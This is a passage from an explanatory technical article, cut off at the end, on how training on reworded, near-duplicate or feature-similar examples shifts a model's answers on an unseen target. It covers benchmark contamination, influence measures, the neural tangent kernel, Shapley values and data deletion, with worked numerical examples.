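# How training on similar examples changes a model's behaviour on an example it never saw

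## What it means to train on neighbours of an example

Training a machine-learning model on one example can change how it handles another. When a model changes its answer on an example (the target) after training only on similar examples (its neighbours), the change is an indirect influence. Indirect influence matters when people rely on the target being absent from the training data. For example, benchmark questions are supposed to be new to the model, and a person who asks a developer to delete a document expects the deletion to have an effect.

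In one question from GSM-8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at two dollars each, so the correct answer for her daily earnings is 18 dollars. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) reworded the test questions, so that Janet's ducks "produce" the eggs and she "consumes" three of them. They trained Llama 2 7B, a small language model from Meta, on the rewordings alone and tested it on the originals. Its accuracy rose from 14.6 to 86.7 per cent, while a copy trained on the original questions reached 100 per cent.

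Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, define an item's degree of contamination as the number of exact copies in the training data times the number of passes over that data. The reworded set contains no exact copies of Janet's question, so the question's degree of contamination is zero even though the model trained on rewordings of it.

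### Training, fine-tuning and embeddings

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable values, called parameters. Training adjusts them to reduce the loss, a number that is small when the network's output is right and large when it is wrong. A language model predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. Its loss on a text is usually the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. −log *p* is about 0.11 when *p* is 0.9 and about 2.3 when *p* is 0.1.

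The gradient of the loss lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. Training moves all the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. *LESS* (2024), a paper on choosing training data, writes one such gradient step on an example *z* as

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜ ∇ℓ(*z*; θₜ)

where θₜ stands for the parameters before the step, ∇ℓ for the gradient of the loss, and ηₜ for the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. Developers usually take many such steps on a huge general collection and then fine-tune: they continue the same process on a smaller set chosen for some purpose. Nothing in the formula confines the effect to *z*. The network uses the same parameters for every input, so a step on the reworded duck question also shifts its answers elsewhere, by an amount that depends on how the gradients of the two examples line up.

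To say which examples count as neighbours, one needs a measure of resemblance. A common one starts from an embedding, a list of numbers that a network assigns to a text or image so that similar items get nearby lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings *u* and *v* is

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

that is, their dot product divided by their lengths. The lists (3, 4) and (6, 8) point the same way and score 1, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) stand at right angles and score 0. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but the calculation is the same.

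### Measuring what one example does to another

The standard definition compares two worlds, one with a training example and one without it. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, extended to language models an idea that Vitaly Feldman had introduced for classifiers. They define the counterfactual influence of a training example *x* on another example *x′* as

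infl(*x* ⇒ *x′*) = E[*M*(*A*(*S*), *x′*) | *x* in *S*] − E[*M*(*A*(*S*), *x′*) | *x* not in *S*]

*S* is a random subset of the training data, *A*(*S*) is the model trained on it, and *M* measures performance, in their case as the share of tokens the model predicts correctly. E is an average over subsets and the randomness of training. The formula subtracts the expected performance without *x* from the expected performance with *x*. When *x* and *x′* are the same example, the result is called self-influence, which Zhang and colleagues treat as a measure of memorisation. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) use loss instead of accuracy and swap the two terms, so a positive value still means that *x* helps.

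Averages are needed because single runs are noisy. Two runs on identical data typically produce different models, since training starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order, and this variation can easily be larger than the effect of one example. According to the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022), estimating one example's effect to within a standard deviation of σ takes on the order of 1/σ² models, so halving the error takes about four times as many. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of the data. Any given example was in the training set of roughly 100 models and missing from the other 300, so they could use the same 400 models for every pair.

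In their results on news articles, the largest influence they list is 0.378, between two copies of one report at nearly identical web addresses. Training on one copy raised accuracy on the other by about 38 percentage points. Two sites' almost identical stories about Pope Benedict XVI scored 0.121. Two write-ups of the same ice hockey game, with some of the wording changed, scored 0.067, and two reports of a turkey recall, one far more detailed than the other, scored 0.036. The models were small, at about 112 million parameters, and were trained for 60 passes over their data, which encourages memorisation, so the ordering of these pairs is more likely to carry over to large models than the numbers are.

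Indirect influence applies the same comparison to a whole set of neighbours *N* and a target *t*, and keeps the target out of both worlds:

ind(*N* ⇒ *t*) = E[*M*(*A*(*B* + *N*), *t*)] − E[*M*(*A*(*B* + *U*), *t*)]

with *B* for the rest of the training data, *U* for unrelated examples equal in number to *N*, and *t* in none of the three. Hammoudeh and Lowd call the combined effect of a set its group influence, and they note that for related examples it is often larger than the sum of the separate effects. Adding up scores for one neighbour at a time can therefore understate what the neighbours do together.

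### Five ways to resemble a target

"Similar" covers several relations, and experiments have found different effects for them.

| Relation to the target | Text: the question about Janet's ducks | Image: a photograph of a golden retriever in a park |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | The same question, character for character | The same picture, pixel for pixel |
| Near-duplicate | The same question with a typing error or one word swapped | The same photograph after cropping, mirroring or a colour shift |
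| Semantic duplicate | The question in other words, or in Chinese | A second photograph of the same dog from a step to the side |
| Topical neighbour | A question about how many boxes of six a farmer fills with 30 hens' eggs | A different golden retriever in a different park |
| Close only in internal features | A hypothetical string of nonsense that produces nearly the same activity inside the network | A picture that looks like noise to people but produces nearly the same activity inside the network |

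Researchers have to choose how similar two examples must be to count as near-duplicates. Meeus and colleagues call an example a near-duplicate when its distance from the target is above zero and below a threshold ε; in their text experiment, they made near-duplicates by replacing a single token of an answer. In *Do we train on test data?*, Barz and Denzler (2019) sorted pairs of images by eye, judging whether both came from the same camera shot. *MONET* (2026), a large open collection of images with captions, uses a similarity threshold of 0.75 in an embedding built for detecting copies. Pairs above the threshold were consistently crops, flips, colour shifts or watermarked versions. Pairs below it included related but visibly different pictures, such as different frames from one series, which stayed in the collection.

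Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, count a training item as a semantic duplicate of a test item only if learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item. The relation can hold in one direction only. A program that flattens lists nested to any depth also flattens lists nested two deep, but a program written for two levels may fail on deeper lists. This definition is harder to apply to images, because the "solution" to a photograph is often just its label, which thousands of unrelated photographs share. Papers also use the term differently. Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, count crops and colour changes as semantic duplicates, while Barz and Denzler would call them near-duplicates. *SemDeDup* classifies images of two golden retrievers in two parks as "semantically redundant"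 data. Percentages of "semantic duplicates" from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

Simple similarity measures fail to distinguish questions on the same topic from questions with the same meaning, and sometimes flag pairs that share little beyond their layout. Yang and colleagues give the example of two different algebra problems, one about groups of order *p*² and the other about groups of order 42, that a search for overlapping strings flags as a match because they have the same true-or-false answer options. In another of their examples, embedding similarity did not reliably separate a reworded question on American history from other questions in the same subject. Text related to a test question can also be something other than a question. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting leaked test items, lists verbatim copies, paraphrases, the document the question was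 written from, and later discussion of the benchmark, and argues that these inflate scores by different mechanisms and to different degrees.

Two examples can be close in a network's features even when people see them as different, as in the last row of the table. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) adjusted random noise until the activity at a chosen stage of a network matched the activity produced by a natural image or a recording of speech. When they matched a late stage of an image network, the network still put the result in the original's class, but people sorting the pictures into 16 categories did little better than chance. Feather and colleagues studied recognition and did not train models on these items. Work on data poisoning (tampering with training data to change what a model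 does) shows that this kind of closeness can also matter in training. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) describes training images that people would assign to one class but that lie near a target from another class in the network's features. Training on these images can make the network put the target in the wrong class, even though the target is not in the training set. A small distance in one network's features does not guarantee a small distance in another's, as noted in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019).

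Ordinary resemblance between texts also depends partly on the model. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) found that as models become more capable, training on a document and training on its translation change the parameters in increasingly similar directions. In weaker models, the direction depends mostly on surface features such as the language. Two texts that are unrelated for a weaker model can therefore be close to duplicates for a more capable one.

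### An experiment with four models

Barz and Denzler tested an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. It misclassified 5.3 per cent of the whole test set, but none of the test images that had a duplicate of some type in the training set. This suggests that training on the duplicates helped, but those test images may also have been easier to classify. To isolate the effect of similar examples, an experimenter has to control what goes into the training data.

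The cleanest design uses four copies of one model. The experimenter fine-tunes one copy on the target, one on neighbours of the target, and one on an equal amount of unrelated data, with the same number of steps and the same learning rate for all three. The fourth copy gets no fine-tuning. The experimenter then tests all four on the target question.

Comparing the neighbour-trained copy with the untouched one gives the total change, which includes general effects of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can teach the expected form of an answer, and it can also damage abilities the model already had. The copy trained on unrelated data undergoes the same general effects, so the gap between it and the neighbour-trained copy is the best estimate of indirect influence. If even the target-trained copy does not improve, the training was too weak to reveal anything, and a null result for the neighbours means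 little. If it does improve, its lead over the neighbour-trained copy shows how much the exact example adds.

Yang and colleagues ran three of these arms and had no group trained on unrelated data. They also gave the original model five worked examples in its prompt and the fine-tuned models none. This change of format is unlikely to account for a rise of 72 points, but their design does not show how much it contributed. Spiesberger and colleagues come closer to having such a group in an experiment on MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems set in short stories. One run used 10,000 ordinary training examples, and two others replaced 500 of these with either semantic duplicates or exact copies of test items. The ordinary examples alone raised the accuracy of one model, Qwen3-8B, by 7.8 points on test questions that had no duplicates in any run, while the accuracy of another, Olmo 3, fell from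 57.4 to 51.0 per cent on such questions between the fifth and tenth pass. Without that run, the experimenters would have attributed these changes to the duplicates.

The unrelated data should share the target's format. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on one question-and-answer benchmark slightly raised contamination scores on other benchmarks with a similar style and structure. For Janet's question, a good control would be word problems in the same layout that need different reasoning. Testing the neighbour-trained copy on the neighbours themselves also helps, since a model can learn a rewording better than the original. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) found that models trained on a paraphrased test had an accuracy gap (original minus paraphrase) of −0.091, after correcting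 for the same gap in a clean model.

The target must also be absent from the model's original training data, which outsiders cannot check for most models. Olmo 3's developers do publish its data, and Spiesberger and colleagues found that one training set contained, word for word, at least 49.5 per cent of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. Starting all four copies from the same model gives them the same prior exposure, but a model that has already partly memorised the target may respond differently to training on neighbours than one that has never seen it.

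### Generalisation as indirect influence

When a model answers a new question correctly, it does so because of training on other examples. This is generalisation, and by the definition above it is also indirect influence. *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning* (2024) describes an experiment that fine-tuned a network trained on pictures of clothing on a single handwritten digit, then measured the effect on other digits. Other instances of the same digit gained most, and 2 and 9, which look somewhat alike, also affected each other. *Datamodels* (2022) reports a similar pattern for CIFAR-10, where the training images with the largest effects on a given test image, helpful or harmful, look like it.

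The influence on an unseen example can be spread over many training examples or concentrated in a few. In the news experiment of Zhang and colleagues, any single training article had close to zero influence on the model's prediction of a typical unseen article, because a great many articles each helped a little. When an unseen article had a near-copy in the training data, a large share of the influence came from that copy. Similarly, a model might learn to answer Janet's question from thousands of assorted arithmetic problems, none of which matters much alone, or from a single rewording of the question.

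Whether the second route counts as cheating depends on what the score is used for. Spiesberger and colleagues use the term "shallow generalisation" for cases where training on duplicates of some test items also improves results on the benchmark's other items but not on related benchmarks. Such a model has learned more than the answers to the duplicated items, but what it learned helps only on similar questions. An arithmetic test predicts how well a model will do on its users' problems only if the model's training examples are about as similar to the test questions as they are to those problems.

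## Why a training step on one example changes answers to similar ones

Ordinary generalisation and the effect of a near-copy both happen because the model uses the same parameters for every input. For a single small training step, a short calculation gives the size of the effect on another example.

### One gradient step on a neighbour

Consider a model whose output is a single number, *f*(*x*; θ), for an input *x* and parameters θ. It takes one gradient step on a neighbour *n* with label *y*, and the loss is half the squared error, ½(*f*(*n*; θ) − *y*)². By the chain rule, the gradient of this loss is the error multiplied by the gradient of the output:

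∇ℓ(*n*; θ) = (*f*(*n*; θ) − *y*) ∇*f*(*n*; θ)

The step subtracts the learning rate η times this gradient, so the parameters change by

Δθ = η (*y* − *f*(*n*; θ)) ∇*f*(*n*; θ)

The target *t* has played no part so far. When the parameters move a little, the output on the target moves by approximately the dot product of its gradient with that movement:

Δ*f*(*t*) ≈ ∇*f*(*t*; θ) · Δθ = η × [∇*f*(*t*; θ) · ∇*f*(*n*; θ)] × (*y* − *f*(*n*; θ))

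The change on the target is therefore the product of the learning rate, the gradient similarity of the two examples, and the error on the neighbour. He and Su (2019) derive the same result for other losses in *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*, with the slope of the loss in place of the error.

If the model already gets the neighbour right, the error is zero and the step doesn't change the output on the target. The step also has no effect on the target if the two gradients are at right angles, however large the error is. If the gradients point in opposing directions, raising the output on the neighbour lowers it on the target. The formula doesn't include the target's label, so neighbours can push the target towards a wrong answer as easily as a right one.

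The term in square brackets is the empirical neural tangent kernel. A kernel is a function that scores the similarity of two inputs, and this one is "empirical" because researchers compute it from an actual network at a particular moment in training. Arthur Jacot and colleagues introduced the neural tangent kernel in 2018, in a theory of infinitely wide networks. Under the theory's assumptions the kernel stays constant throughout training, but in real networks it can change. The kernel's score for two inputs can differ from the similarity of their embeddings.

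### A model with two weights

A linear model multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds up the results. The gradient of its output is the input's feature vector, and the formula above is exact. Suppose there are two weights, both starting at zero. The target has features (1, 0), the neighbour has features (0.8, 0.6), and both have the label 1. Both feature vectors have length 1, so their dot product and cosine similarity are both 0.8.

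At a learning rate of 0.5, one step on the neighbour moves the target's output by 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.4. A step on the target itself would move it by 0.5. The step on the neighbour also brings the neighbour's own output to 0.5, which halves its error, so a second step on the neighbour adds only 0.2 to the target's output and a third adds 0.1. With more steps, the total approaches 0.8.

| What the model trains on | Final output on the target |
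|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| The target, for one step | 0.5 |
| The neighbour, for one step | 0.4 |
| The neighbour, until the model fits it | 0.8 |
| The neighbour with the label −1, until the model fits it | −0.8 |
| The neighbour and a second one at (0.8, −0.6), both labelled 1, until the model fits both | 1.25 |

The last result follows from the target's position between its neighbours. The features (1, 0) are 0.625 times the sum of (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), so any linear model that gives 1 on both neighbours must give 0.625 × 2 = 1.25 on the target, whatever its starting weights. If the model trains on only the first neighbour, its output on the target depends on the starting weights, and starting at (0.6, −0.8) instead of zero gives an output of 1.4. Neighbours on both sides can therefore determine the model's answer to an example it never trains on. In a large network, which has far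 more parameters than a target has neighbours, a few neighbours usually determine only part of the answer.

A larger influence on the output can make the prediction worse. Training on the second neighbour raises the target's output from 0.8, which is slightly too low, to 1.25, which is too high, so the loss on the target rises from 0.020 to 0.031.

The example also shows why effects do not simply add. Each neighbour alone brings the target's output to 0.8, but the two together bring it to 1.25 rather than 1.6. Their gradient similarity is 0.28, so fitting one also removes part of the error on the other. Removing either neighbour from the pair lowers the target's output by 0.45. The two removal effects add up to 0.9, less than the 1.25 that the pair contributes, because the remaining neighbour partly makes up for the missing one. This compensation is one reason for the gap that Hammoudeh and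 Lowd noted between group influence and the sum of separate effects.

### Three factors in a language model

A language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary instead of a single number. It first calculates a raw score for each token, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, divide the effect of one step into three factors. For a single predicted token, the change in the target's log-probabilities is

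Δ log π(*t*) ≈ −η *A*(*t*) *K*(*t*, *n*) *G*(*n*)

where π(*t*) is the list of probabilities on the target. The approximation leaves out terms that shrink with the square of the learning rate.

*G*, the gap on the neighbour, is the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer, which has a 1 for the right token and a 0 for every other. It sets the direction and strength of the push, and it shrinks as the model learns the neighbour. *K* is the empirical neural tangent kernel again, now a table with one entry for each pair of tokens. Each entry is the dot product of one logit's gradient on the target with one logit's gradient on the neighbour. *A* depends only on what the model currently predicts for the target. It subtracts the average change, weighted by the current probabilities, from each token's change, so the probabilities still sum to one.

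Suppose the neighbour is the reworded question about Janet's ducks, and the model gives three single-token answers, 18, 9 and 32, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Since 18 is correct, *G* is (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2). To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that each logit's gradient on one question overlaps only with the same logit's gradient on the other, and that this overlap times the learning rate is 0.1. There is some support for this simplification in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, where Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that gradients for different outputs of a language model were nearly at right angles, with similarities below 0.02. A training step on the neighbour then raises the logit for 18 by 0.05 on the original question and lowers the logits for 9 and 32 by 0.03 and 0.02.

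If the model gave the three answers to the original question probabilities of 20, 50 and 30 per cent, the weighted average of the pushes would be −0.011. Subtracting this average from the push on 18 gives a rise of 0.061 in its log-probability, which takes its probability from 20 to about 21.3 per cent. If the model instead gave 18 a probability of 90 per cent and each of the others 5 per cent, the same pushes would raise the probability of 18 only to about 90.7 per cent.

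Ren and Sutherland illustrate this with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. One training step on a picture of a 4 raised the probability of the label "4" for other pictures of 4s. It also raised that probability for pictures of 9s, which look similar, but barely changed it for digits that look different. For the 9s, the change was towards the wrong answer, as with the label −1 in the two-weight model.

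For an answer of many tokens, the formula becomes a sum over all the tokens of the neighbour's answer, and the kernel depends on the answers as well as the questions. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, avoids this complication by applying the formula only to the first token of the answer.

Repeated steps can reverse the effect on a similar answer. Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned several models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 questions with preferred answers. For 500 of the questions, they tracked the probability of other answers that were not in the training data. Rewordings of the preferred answers, written by ChatGPT, became slightly more likely at first and then gradually less likely. Random strings of words became less likely from the start. Ren and Sutherland explain the reversal by two opposing effects. Training on an answer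 makes similar answers more likely, but this effect weakens as the gap *G* closes. The probabilities of all possible answers must also sum to one, so as the exact training answer becomes more likely, less probability is left for the rest. Test scores need not fall in the same way, because a model can become less likely to produce a particular rewording and still answer the question correctly more often.

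In reinforcement learning, a model samples several answers to a question, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. *Behavior Injection* (2025) derives the effect of one such step under simplifying assumptions. The result again includes a gradient-similarity term, but the factor √(α(1 − α)) replaces the error, where α is the share of sampled answers that are correct. The factor is 0.5 when half the answers are correct, 0.3 when nine in ten are, and zero when all or none are, so a neighbour that the model always solves or always fails has no effect on the target.

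The kernel may also help to explain damage to tasks that seem unrelated to the training data. In *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) taught Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that reads images and text, to solve jigsaw puzzles. After 200 steps of training on bare answers, its score on RefCOCO, a test of finding described objects in pictures, fell from 88.8 to 6.1. The score of another copy, trained on worked solutions from a model that had learned the puzzles through reinforcement learning, fell only to 84.6. The kernel between the training data and the older tasks was much larger for the bare answers. The damage was worst on tasks whose output format resembles that of the puzzles, which suggests that gradient similarity can reflect an answer's form as well as its subject. The two training sets also differed in other ways, including answer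 length, so the comparison does not show that the kernel caused the difference in damage.

### Swapping the target and the neighbour

The same reasoning gives the change in the target's loss after a step on the neighbour:

Δℓ(*t*) ≈ −η ∇ℓ(*t*; θ) · ∇ℓ(*n*; θ)

A dot product does not depend on the order of its terms, so a step on the target would change the neighbour's loss by the same amount. In *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis*, Ko, Kang and colleagues (2024) propose that a similar symmetry holds beyond a single step. They expect how much a training example changes the loss on a test example to correlate with how much training on the test example changes the loss on the training example.

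If this is right, researchers can find the training examples that matter for one target with much less compute. They can train the model briefly on the target and see which training examples' losses change. Measuring those losses only requires running the model on each example, which is faster than calculating a gradient for each one.

For logistic regression, a simple classifier that reaches almost the same result on every run, Ko and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the two directions on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. For a convolutional network, a common type of image network, the effects of single examples were too noisy to compare, so they used 30 groups of training images and found a rank correlation of 0.88. They gave the groups different shares of wrong labels, from none to all, which made the effects large enough to measure. However, much of the correlation may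 come from the wrong labels rather than from resemblance between images.

The symmetry holds for changes in loss, but not always for changes in output. Once the two-weight model has fitted the neighbour, another step on the neighbour leaves the target's output at 0.8. But a step on the target, which still has an error of 0.2, moves the neighbour's output by 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.08. To first order, neither step changes the other example's loss, because the slope of the neighbour's loss is zero.

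### Local elasticity

For the formula to explain why neighbours matter more than other examples, the kernel has to be larger for similar pairs. He and Su tested this in 2019. They call a classifier locally elastic if a step on *x* changes its prediction on *x′* a lot when the two are similar and only a little when they are not. Their measure is the change on *x′* as a share of the change on *x*:

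*S*(*x*, *x′*) = |*f*(*x′*; θ⁺) − *f*(*x′*; θ)| / |*f*(*x*; θ⁺) − *f*(*x*; θ)|

where θ⁺ stands for the parameters after a step on *x*. In the two-weight model, a step on the neighbour gives 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

He and Su compared ordinary networks with linear ones of the same size, on two artificial sets of points arranged in curved or box-like shapes. In the ordinary networks, the influence of a training step on one point faded steadily with distance from that point. The correlation between distance and their measure of this influence was −0.97 on one set and −0.92 on the other. For the linear networks, the correlations were weaker, at −0.48 and −0.14.

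Linear models behave differently because any step can greatly change the output at a point far from the origin. In the two-weight model, the point (8, 6) is ten times as far out as the neighbour, and a step on the neighbour changes the output at that point by 5, compared with 0.5 at the neighbour. An ordinary network has units that switch on for some inputs and off for others. For a two-layer network with random weights, He and Su show that the linear model's ratio is multiplied by the share of the units active on *x* that are also active on *x′*, so two inputs that activate different units have little influence on each other, even when their features are large.

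He and Su also checked whether the measure could sort real images. They trained networks to tell a mixture of two digits from other digits, without labelling which of the two each picture showed, and recorded how each step changed the predictions on the other pictures. Grouping the pictures by these changes separated 5s from 9s with 89.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 58.8 per cent for a linear network and 50 per cent for guessing. The same procedure failed on 3s and 5s, with 50.3 per cent accuracy. Results on CIFAR-10 were modestly better than chance, and a small residual network, which has shortcuts between its layers, did not seem to be locally elastic. The experiments support local elasticity as a tendency that varies with the network and the data.

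Later work found that the effect depends on the stage of training. *Dynamics of Local Elasticity During Training of Neural Nets* (Dan, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) tracked the measure over whole training runs. When networks learned to predict a number, the measure started low, rose quickly and then stayed high. A low value means that a step has mostly local effects, so early steps had the most local effects and later steps changed predictions more widely. For classification, Dan and colleagues compared changes in the predicted probabilities, averaged over many pairs of images. A step on one image changed predictions for images in its own class more than for those in other classes, and the within-class value stayed roughly constant during training. He and Su had found clearer grouping with partly trained networks than with random ones, which also suggests that effects are not always most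 local early in training.

To first order, the learning rate and the error on *x* cancel out of the ratio *S*, leaving the kernel for the pair divided by the kernel of *x* with itself. The rise in *S* that Dan and colleagues observed therefore implies that the kernel changed as the networks learned.

### Does the kernel stay the same?

If the kernel stayed fixed, a researcher could calculate it once and use it to predict the effect of a whole training run. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) reports that in a small digit-reading network, the size of the kernel changed considerably over about 1,000 passes through the data, but the ranking of which digits most affected which others stayed fairly stable after an erratic start. A researcher could therefore use the ranking to predict which digits will most affect a given digit, but not how large the effects will be.

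Fine-tuning starts from a trained model and usually changes it less than training from scratch would. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to judge the sentiment of financial texts. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged. The kernel changed in size, but its cosine similarity with the starting kernel, treating each kernel's entries as one long list, stayed above 0.99. They also compared the fine-tuned models with a calculation that keeps the kernel fixed. The calculation was 71.6 per cent accurate on financial tasks, against 77.3 per cent for fine-tuning, but it was slightly more accurate than fine-tuning on legal and psychological tasks.

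The cosine similarity between the old and new tables of kernel values can stay above 0.99 even when the value for a particular pair of examples changes a lot. Suppose two examples each have a kernel value of 1 with themselves and 0.1 with each other. If the value between them rises to 0.2, the influence of one on the other doubles, but the cosine similarity between the tables is still 0.995. Wang and colleagues prove that when the kernel's direction stays nearly constant, training proceeds as it would with the starting kernel on a rescaled timeline, apart from a bounded disturbance. At a cosine of 0.99, their bound allows a disturbance of up to 14 per cent of the main term's greatest possible size at any moment, and these disturbances can build up. The stability they found makes the starting kernel a plausible guide to average effects in light fine-tuning, but it does not establish the effect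 on a single target.

Wang and colleagues' data-selection results are also mixed. They gave each model 1,000 examples from a specialist field, plus 9,000 general examples chosen in different ways. Llama3-8B-Instruct scored an average of 76.6 with general examples chosen by the kernel, 74.3 with a random choice, and 73.9 with examples chosen by the similarity of loss gradients, a closely related measure. For Qwen3-8B, both measures did better than a random choice.

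### Many examples and many steps

Over one pass through the data, the first-order change in a network's prediction for an example is the sum of the effects of training on its neighbours and, if it is in the training set, on its own label. Ren used this sum to explain how networks learn mislabelled examples. On artificial data with known class probabilities, a network's prediction for a mislabelled example first moved towards the class that its neighbours implied, then turned towards the wrong label and ended there. Early in training, the errors on all examples are of similar size, so the many neighbours together have more effect than the single label. As the network learns the neighbours, their errors shrink and the example's own label comes to have the larger effect. An example outside the training set has no second phase, because the network never trains on its label.

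Ren's sum assumes that the kernel and the target's predictions stay fixed during the pass. This assumption becomes less accurate as training continues. Adding or removing a large group of examples also moves the parameters too far for a first-order approximation to be reliable. Ko and colleagues say that current theory does not adequately describe such changes.

Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, measured how quickly the approximation fails. They trained a finished model further, once on its full training set and once with a single example left out, and measured the model's sensitivity to that example by the difference between the two results. They did this for 50 to 100 examples, one at a time, subtracted the average effect of further training, and repeated everything with 100 random orderings of the data.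 They then compared these measured effects with the estimates of several attribution methods, which try to trace a model's behaviour to its training examples.

On data in tables, such as records of concrete strength, gradient similarity often matched the measured effects well after a little further training, but the match declined as training continued. Methods that also account for the loss's curvature gave a steadier match, but never one as close as gradient similarity's best. The agreement was much lower throughout for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and a language model fine-tuned to judge film reviews. Wei and colleagues concede that the gradient-based estimates may not resemble the measured effects in these two cases. Averaging over more orderings improved the match, mostly within the first 10 or 20, so noise accounts for part of the disagreement.

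These tests use examples already in the training set. Wei and colleagues suggest applying further training to new data as well, and the four-model experiment described earlier does this for a group of neighbours. Further training takes much more compute than calculating a dot product, but it accounts for the changes in the kernel and the overlap between neighbours that the first-order formula omits.

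## Shared influence: removing an example while its neighbours remain

In the two-weight model, two neighbours together brought the target's output to 1.25, but removing either one lowered it by only 0.45. This gap can widen as the training examples become more similar. In the extreme case, a model depends heavily on a group of examples, but removing any one of them doesn't change it.

### Three interchangeable examples

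The most direct way to find out what an example does is to train again without it. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, write the influence of a training example *z* as

Inf(*z*) = *m*(θ\*(*D*)) − *m*(θ\*(*D* \ *z*))

The leave-one-out influence of a training example *z* is the change in a measurement *m*(θ\*) when the model is trained on *D* \ *z*, the training set without *z*, instead of the full set *D*. Here θ\* stands for the parameters that training produces, and *m* can be any measurement of the model, such as its probability of answering a target correctly. Group influence is the same quantity for a set of examples instead of *z*. The counterfactual influence that Zhang and colleagues measured averages over random subsets of the data, some of which lack the example's neighbours, whereas leave-one-out always keeps them.

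Suppose a training set contains three rewordings, A, B and C, of the question about Janet's ducks, and nothing else that teaches the same solution. The model answers the original question correctly with a probability of 0.2 if it is trained on none of them, and 0.8 if it is trained on one or more. Removing A leaves B and C, so the probability stays at 0.8 and A's leave-one-out influence is zero. The same goes for B and for C. Removing all three lowers the probability to 0.2, so their group influence is 0.6.

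The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the group's effect among its members. Each example's share is the average rise it produces when added, taken over every possible order of adding the examples. A comes first in two of the six orders and adds 0.6 each time. In the other four it comes after B or C and adds nothing, so its share is 0.2.

| Measure | Each rewording | Sum over the three |
|---|---|---|
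| Leave-one-out influence | 0 | 0 |
| Counterfactual influence, with each rewording in a random half of the training sets | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Shapley value | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Removing all three at once | – | 0.6 |

In the second row, A matters only when B and C are both missing. This happens a quarter of the time, so A's average effect is a quarter of 0.6, or 0.15.

Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, prove the general result for groups in which any one member provides the group's full value. Every member of a group of two or more has a leave-one-out influence of zero, and its Shapley value is the value lost by removing the whole group, divided by the group's size. A's Shapley value of 0.2 does not predict the effect of deleting A, which is 0 if B or C remains and 0.6 if both are gone. Both measures can also make large groups look unimportant. In an artificial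 example in *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026), only a point alone in its cluster had any leave-one-out influence, and points in larger clusters had smaller Shapley values.

An example's leave-one-out influence can be zero even when the training set contains no copies of it. In *Integrated Influence*, Yang, Gu and Sun (2025) fit a curve to a handful of points, one of which lies exactly on the curve determined by its neighbours. Refitting without that point leaves the curve unchanged, even right beside the removed point. They conclude that leaving out one example removes only the information unique to it, not the information it shares with the others.

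They also show that influence functions, which estimate leave-one-out influence from gradients instead of retraining, can give a misleading zero. With a squared error, the estimate is zero for every example that the model fits exactly. The fit may be exact because neighbours support it, or because the model memorised that one example, and deletion has opposite results in the two cases. An exact formula for ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, separates them. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning*, derive a version of it that, with the penalty held fixed, reads

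error after deletion = error before deletion / (1 − *h*)

where *h* is the example's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the example holds the prediction in place. Take a model with one weight, a penalty of 0.01, and an example whose feature and label are both 1. If the training set holds a single copy, the error is 0.0099 and the leverage 0.990, so deletion raises the error to 1. If it holds three copies, the error is 0.0033 and the leverage 0.332, so deleting one raises the error only to 0.005. The trained model fits the example almost perfectly either way.

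### Correcting the sum for pairs

Most methods estimate the influence of a group by adding up the influence of its members. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for every pair. Their estimate of how much the loss on a target changes when a group *S* is removed is

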